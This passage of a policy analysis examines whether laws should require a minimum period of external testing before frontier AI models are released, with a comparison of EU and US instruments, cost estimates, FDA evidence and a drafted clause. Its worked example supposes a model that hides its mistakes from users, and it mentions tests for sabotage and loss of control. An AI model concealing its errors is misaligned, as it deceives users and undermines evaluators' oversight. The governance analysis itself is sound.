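California, New York and Illinois have their own laws on frontier AI, and AEF-1 is a standard for external evaluators. To guarantee time for testing, a rule must state a number of days and the event that starts the count. A duty to test a model or publish the results is not enough, because a developer could fulfil it after a single afternoon of testing. A deadline for reporting an incident is not enough either, because it limits how long the developer may take to report, not how soon it may release a model. The table omits these laws and AEF-1 because it is unconfirmed whether any of them requires a minimum period. It also omits newer proposals, such as the California plans for independent monitors inside AI companies that *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and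 Ford, 2026) describes.

| Instrument | Binding on developers? | Length | Start of the clock | Who gets the time | Power to delay release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | None stated | None stated | Nobody specified | No approval needed before release, but the Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| EU code, Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 | No, voluntary | "At least 20 business days", as an example | None stated | The developer's evaluation team and external evaluators | None in the code |
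| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Voluntary to enter | None announced | None announced | CAISI and other US agencies | None announced |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | No, voluntary | Up to 30 days | Counted back from planned release to other trusted partners | US government | None |
| US cyber-testing framework, August 2026 | No, voluntary | Unpublished as of 10 September | Unpublished as of 10 September | US government | Unpublished, but developers can decline the tests |
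| US-first request, September 2026 | No, and reversed in October | None stated | None stated | US agencies first, then the UK institute | None over release, but it could delay the UK's access |

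## Deciding whether to require a minimum evaluation period and how to write one

A minimum evaluation period would bar a developer from releasing a model until testers have had a stated amount of time. Neither the EU code nor the US order sets such a minimum, because the code is voluntary and gives 20 business days only as an example, and the order's 30 days are a maximum.

Advocates of slower or better-checked AI development have made arguments that support such a rule. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article, proposes that voluntary pledges between AI companies lead to binding rules and eventually to an international body that enforces them. Charnock and colleagues make the technical case for longer access, although their paper classifies kinds of access and does not propose a law. They write in one place that the EU code describes 20 business days as "appropriate"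 for most evaluations, and in another that the code requires them. A law with a binding minimum would remove that ambiguity.

### Binding every rival

A developer that tests for longer than its rivals may lose customers to them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of an AI race between two players. In one of its four outcomes, both players would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will carry on. A minimum evaluation period that covered both would remove much of that fear, because neither could get ahead by cutting its tests short. In another outcome, the leader pauses while the player behind speeds up. In that case, a rule that covered only the leader would help its rival.

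Companies could agree on a minimum among themselves, but rivals that coordinate their release dates may break competition law. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver to let AI companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress. A minimum set by law would not depend on such a waiver. It would also not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries, which is one of the tests that *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes for rules on AI that automates AI research.

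Cautious countries are harder to protect than cautious companies. A national law can cover every model offered for sale in the country, wherever the developer is based, as aviation regulators do with foreign aircraft, but it cannot easily stop people from downloading a model that a foreign developer has published for anyone to run. According to The Korea Times, the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU about 5 per cent. A US law would therefore reach far more of the industry directly than an EU law, which would depend on developers wanting European customers.

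The size of the lead also matters. Epoch AI, a research group, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of AI capability. On that index, the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six months earlier. A four-week wait would use up roughly a sixth of a six-month lead. If the developer kept training its next model during the tests, the loss would not grow with each new model, because every release would come four weeks later than it otherwise would. A country whose developers led by only a month would lose nearly all of its lead.

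### What 20 business days cost a developer

Epoch AI found that 17 models led its index in turn between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. If a developer waits 20 business days, or four weeks, and its rivals keep to their release dates, a seven-week lead shrinks to three weeks. With the same delay, a model that would have led for less than four weeks would never reach the top.

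This calculation assumes that the developer would otherwise have released the model untested, that nothing else needed doing during the four weeks, and that the rule did not apply to its rivals. Changing these assumptions lowers the estimated cost.

| Situation | Delay to the release | Time at the top |
|---|---|---|
| No testing before, rivals do not wait | 4 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Two weeks of testing before, rivals do not wait | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
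| Evaluators spend two of the four weeks on an early checkpoint while training continues | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Every rival also waits four weeks | 4 weeks | 7 weeks |

In the last case, the developer still loses four weeks of sales from the new model, although it keeps selling the old one. Testing early checkpoints reduces the delay only if the results still hold for the released version, so it helps less if the developer changes the model heavily at the end.

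The seven-week figure also exaggerates how quickly companies lose the lead. Epoch AI records a change of leader whenever a new model raises the top score, even if the increase is within the margin of error or the same company made both models. Its scores imply that three OpenAI models, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, successively held the top place from 10 June to 18 November 2025. OpenAI therefore led for at least 23 weeks, and a four-week delay would have shortened that lead by about 17 per cent at most. GPT-4 alone led for 352 days, which the same delay would have shortened by 8 per cent.

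Developers might also have to wait for an evaluator. An evaluator that tests one model at a time, for four weeks each, can test only 13 a year. If a law covered more models than the available evaluators could handle, the delay would be longer than the period the law required.

Delays harm customers too. A model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities can help defenders repair them, and every week of testing postpones those repairs. Fist and colleagues think policies should slow the spread of existing capabilities as little as possible. A minimum period meets that standard reasonably well, because it applies only to new models and leaves older ones on sale. For urgent defensive work, the law could let a small group of defenders use the new model while the tests continue. This would be less safe, because the model could misbehave on the defenders' systems.

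### Protecting evaluators from a shrinking window

An external evaluator in a voluntary arrangement has little power to refuse a short window. If it turns down five days, the developer can offer them to another evaluator or release the model without an external evaluation. A legal minimum would settle the length of the window before negotiations began, so the two sides could concentrate on tools and information.

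A minimum evaluation period would also be easy to check. A regulator would need only the date the evaluators received the model, which both sides can document, and the release date, which is usually public. To enforce a duty to give "adequate" time, the regulator would need experts to argue about how much time each evaluation required. The FAA kept engine type as the criterion for its 300-hour minimum for a similar reason.

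Checking that an evaluation lasted the minimum period does not establish that anyone used the time well. Boeing had more than eleven months to repeat its failure analysis after redesigning MCAS, but did not. An evaluator could likewise have a model for 20 days, run two familiar benchmarks and satisfy a rule that counted only days. Aviation's minimum flight hours are useful partly because regulators also specify what kind of flying counts and require many other demonstrations.

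A minimum may also become the normal length. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that an outside evaluator had had access for more than five weeks. A company that gives that much time might cut it to four weeks if the law required only four. For evaluators who now get a week, a four-week minimum would still be a large improvement. The law can limit cuts to longer evaluations by giving someone the power to extend the period when the results leave a serious question unanswered.

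### Evidence from drug-review deadlines

Research on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers some evidence of how deadlines affect safety decisions. In 2008 the FDA was promising to decide on 90 per cent of new drug applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. That March, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard University and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

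The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, the drugs approved at other times would be a small and possibly unusual comparison group. The FDA also said it had recently relaxed its rules on meeting the deadlines.

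Carpenter corrected the mistakes the FDA had found, but said the agency's own records also contained errors and that his conclusion still held. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15 per cent later turned out to have severe safety problems, compared with 5 per cent of the others. That is about 13 drugs, compared with the four or five expected at the lower rate.

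Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again found that decisions cluster before deadlines, and linked the deadlines to safety problems after approval. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, objected that the analysis contained data errors and omitted obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found that the link to safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". A later review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, describes the Carpenter result as suggesting a potential link.

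The piling-up is well supported, since even the FDA official who criticized the 2008 study described it. The harm is much less certain. A drug with unclear risks probably takes longer to review, which makes it more likely to reach the deadline, and it is also more likely to cause trouble later, even if nobody hurried. Carpenter himself said that no single case showed that two more months would have helped, and he preferred hiring more reviewers to setting deadlines.

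The drug studies concern deadlines, which set the latest date for a decision, so they do not show that a minimum, which sets the earliest, would cause hasty decisions. They are still relevant because developers would probably plan around a minimum. If a developer schedules its launch for day 21, the end of a 20-day minimum becomes the evaluators' deadline, and many of their results are likely to arrive on days 19 and 20. The law should therefore require the results some days before release. Carpenter's preference for more staff also applies, because two evaluators may achieve less in 20 days than eight would in ten.

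### A worked clause

The following clause is invented, and its numbers are starting points for negotiation. It combines a minimum period with a list of required tests.

1. A developer may release a covered model only after external evaluators have had it for at least 20 business days, have completed every applicable test on the regulator's list, and have delivered their results at least three full business days before the release.
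2. The period starts on the first full business day on which the evaluators have a version that the developer intends to release, with the tools, usage limits and information that the list specifies. Up to ten days of work on an earlier checkpoint count towards the 20 if the evaluators confirm that the results apply to the later version.
3. If the developer then changes the model or its safeguards in a way that could alter a listed result, the evaluators must repeat the affected tests and have at least ten business days with the changed version.
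4. The period is five business days for a minor update and 40 for a large advance in capability. The regulator decides which applies, after hearing the evaluators.
5. A developer may issue an urgent fix to a released model at once if the fix is meant only to reduce a risk. It must tell the regulator the same day, and the evaluators must test the fix within ten business days.
6. Before staff use the model for anything except testing and finishing it, the evaluators must have had five business days to run the listed tests for sabotage and loss of control.
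7. The regulator may let named defenders use the model early, may shorten the period in an emergency, and may extend it by up to 20 business days to resolve a serious question. If the listed tests are unfinished after 60 business days, the regulator decides whether the release can go ahead. It must publish its reasons in every case, and a launch date is not a valid reason.

Business days are safer than calendar days, because a developer could otherwise start the period just before a holiday. Twenty-eight calendar days from 18 December 2026 contain 18 US business days, or 13 if the evaluator closes from 24 December to 1 January. A rule that requires only completed tests avoids this problem, but the period can then be very short if the tests are quick, and a slow evaluator can hold up a release indefinitely. The clause therefore sets a minimum period and sends the decision to the regulator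 after 60 days.

The start of the period is the easiest point to manipulate. A developer could send the evaluators a login on Monday but withhold the agent software until Thursday, so the clause starts the count only when the evaluators have everything they need. Counting some work on early checkpoints rewards developers for involving evaluators sooner. The ten-day limit on that work ensures the evaluators still spend at least half the normal period on a version intended for release.

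After a change, the clause requires the evaluators to repeat only the affected tests and guarantees them at least ten business days with the changed version. Restarting all 20 days after every change would give developers a reason not to fix problems that the tests uncover, but if changes never led to more testing, developers could send evaluators a harmless version and release another. Someone still has to judge what a change could affect. A new colour scheme in the chat window affects none of the results, but further training to make the model refuse fewer requests could affect nearly every listed result, even if the developer intended it to change only harmless conversations.

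Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of evaluator access, which can roughly guide how long the minimum period should be. They suggest basic access for a minor update or a low-risk model, deeper access for a significant jump in capability, and the deepest for a step-change. The levels describe what evaluators can see and do, but evaluators with deeper access also need more time to use it.

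A numerical threshold for a "large advance" would be difficult to defend. GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 161 on Epoch AI's index, roughly three points above GPT-5.4 Pro, but its uncertainty range is 158 to 170. If a law required 40 days for a gain of five points, the regulator could not reliably determine which period applied. The regulator must also choose the length before the tests have shown how capable the model is. It could start every new model at 20 days, extend the period if early results are surprising, and allow five days only when the evaluators agree that the update is minor.

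Urgent fixes need an exemption because a delay could leave users exposed to a known danger. If people have found a way to make a released model explain how to build a weapon, the developer should block that method the same day. The exemption must be narrow because almost any new version fixes something, so a developer could present a major upgrade as a safety patch. Testing the fix after release would reveal such abuse and catch fixes that cause new problems.

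Internal use is the hardest part to enforce. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but not underground, because other countries could not detect underground tests from a distance. Similarly, outsiders can see a public launch but not whether a company's engineers already use the model to write code. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to that of employees. They could check when internal use began and run the five-day tests without waiting for a formal handover. Without them, enforcing the sixth paragraph of the clause would depend largely on the developer's honesty and on whistleblowers.

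The power to waive the period needs to be written as carefully as its length. A regulator that both wrote the list of tests and could excuse a developer from it would combine two roles. The Federation of American Scientists complains that the NSA also combines two roles under the US order. The federation proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres do not rely on money from the developers they would assess, so a law could require one of them to publish an opinion before the regulator grants a waiver.

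Waivers can also favour large AI companies, which have the lawyers and contacts to seek them, while a newcomer would have to complete the full evaluation period. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation that governs them. Fist and colleagues warn against creating regulatory powers that are likely to be misused, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. Publishing the reasons for each waiver would at least let newcomers ask for the same treatment.

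### Three rules applied to one release

Suppose a developer gives external evaluators a new flagship model on the morning of business day 1 and plans to launch it on day 21. The regulator lists six tests. Separate teams can run them at the same time, and the longest takes nine business days, including the write-up. On the morning of day 16, the developer delivers a retrained version that refuses fewer harmless requests. The retraining could change all six results.

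The table compares a fixed period of 20 business days that never restarts, a rule that requires the six tests on the released version but sets no minimum time, and the worked clause, which combines the two.

| Rule | Earliest release of the original version | Earliest release of the retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed period | Day 21 | Day 21 |
| Required test list | Day 10 | Day 25 |
| Minimum period and list | Day 21 | Day 28 |

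The fixed period allows the retrained version to be released after five days of testing, before the evaluators could repeat the longest test. Even for the original version, it does not require anyone to run all six tests. Its advantage is that everyone knows the release date from the start.

The test list works better for the retrained version. Repeating the tests takes from day 16 to day 24, so the developer can release that version on day 25. But the list leaves little time to investigate unexpected problems. Suppose the evaluators notice at the end of day 7 that the original model hides its mistakes from users, which none of the six tests covers. The evaluators have two days to investigate if the developer releases the model as soon as the list is complete. Under the worked clause, they have ten days because their results are not due until the end of day 17.

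For the retrained version, the worked clause requires the same repeated tests, then three days for the developer and the regulator to read the results. This moves the release to day 28, nine calendar days after the planned launch, which is about 18 per cent of a seven-week lead. The developer can avoid waiting until day 28 by launching the original version, which has been through the whole process, on day 21 and replacing it with the retrained version a week later. OpenAI had a similar fallback for GPT-4o.

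The ranking depends on how long the listed tests take. If the longest took 25 business days, the 20-day minimum would make no difference to the original version. The list alone would allow a release on day 26, and the worked clause would allow one on day 29 because it adds three reading days. If automation cut the tests to two days, the list alone would allow a release on day 3, and only the minimum period would give people time to read the transcripts and follow up on what they found. A regulator therefore has more reason to include a minimum number of days if it expects faster tests, and can rely more on the list if it expects long laboratory or software tasks.
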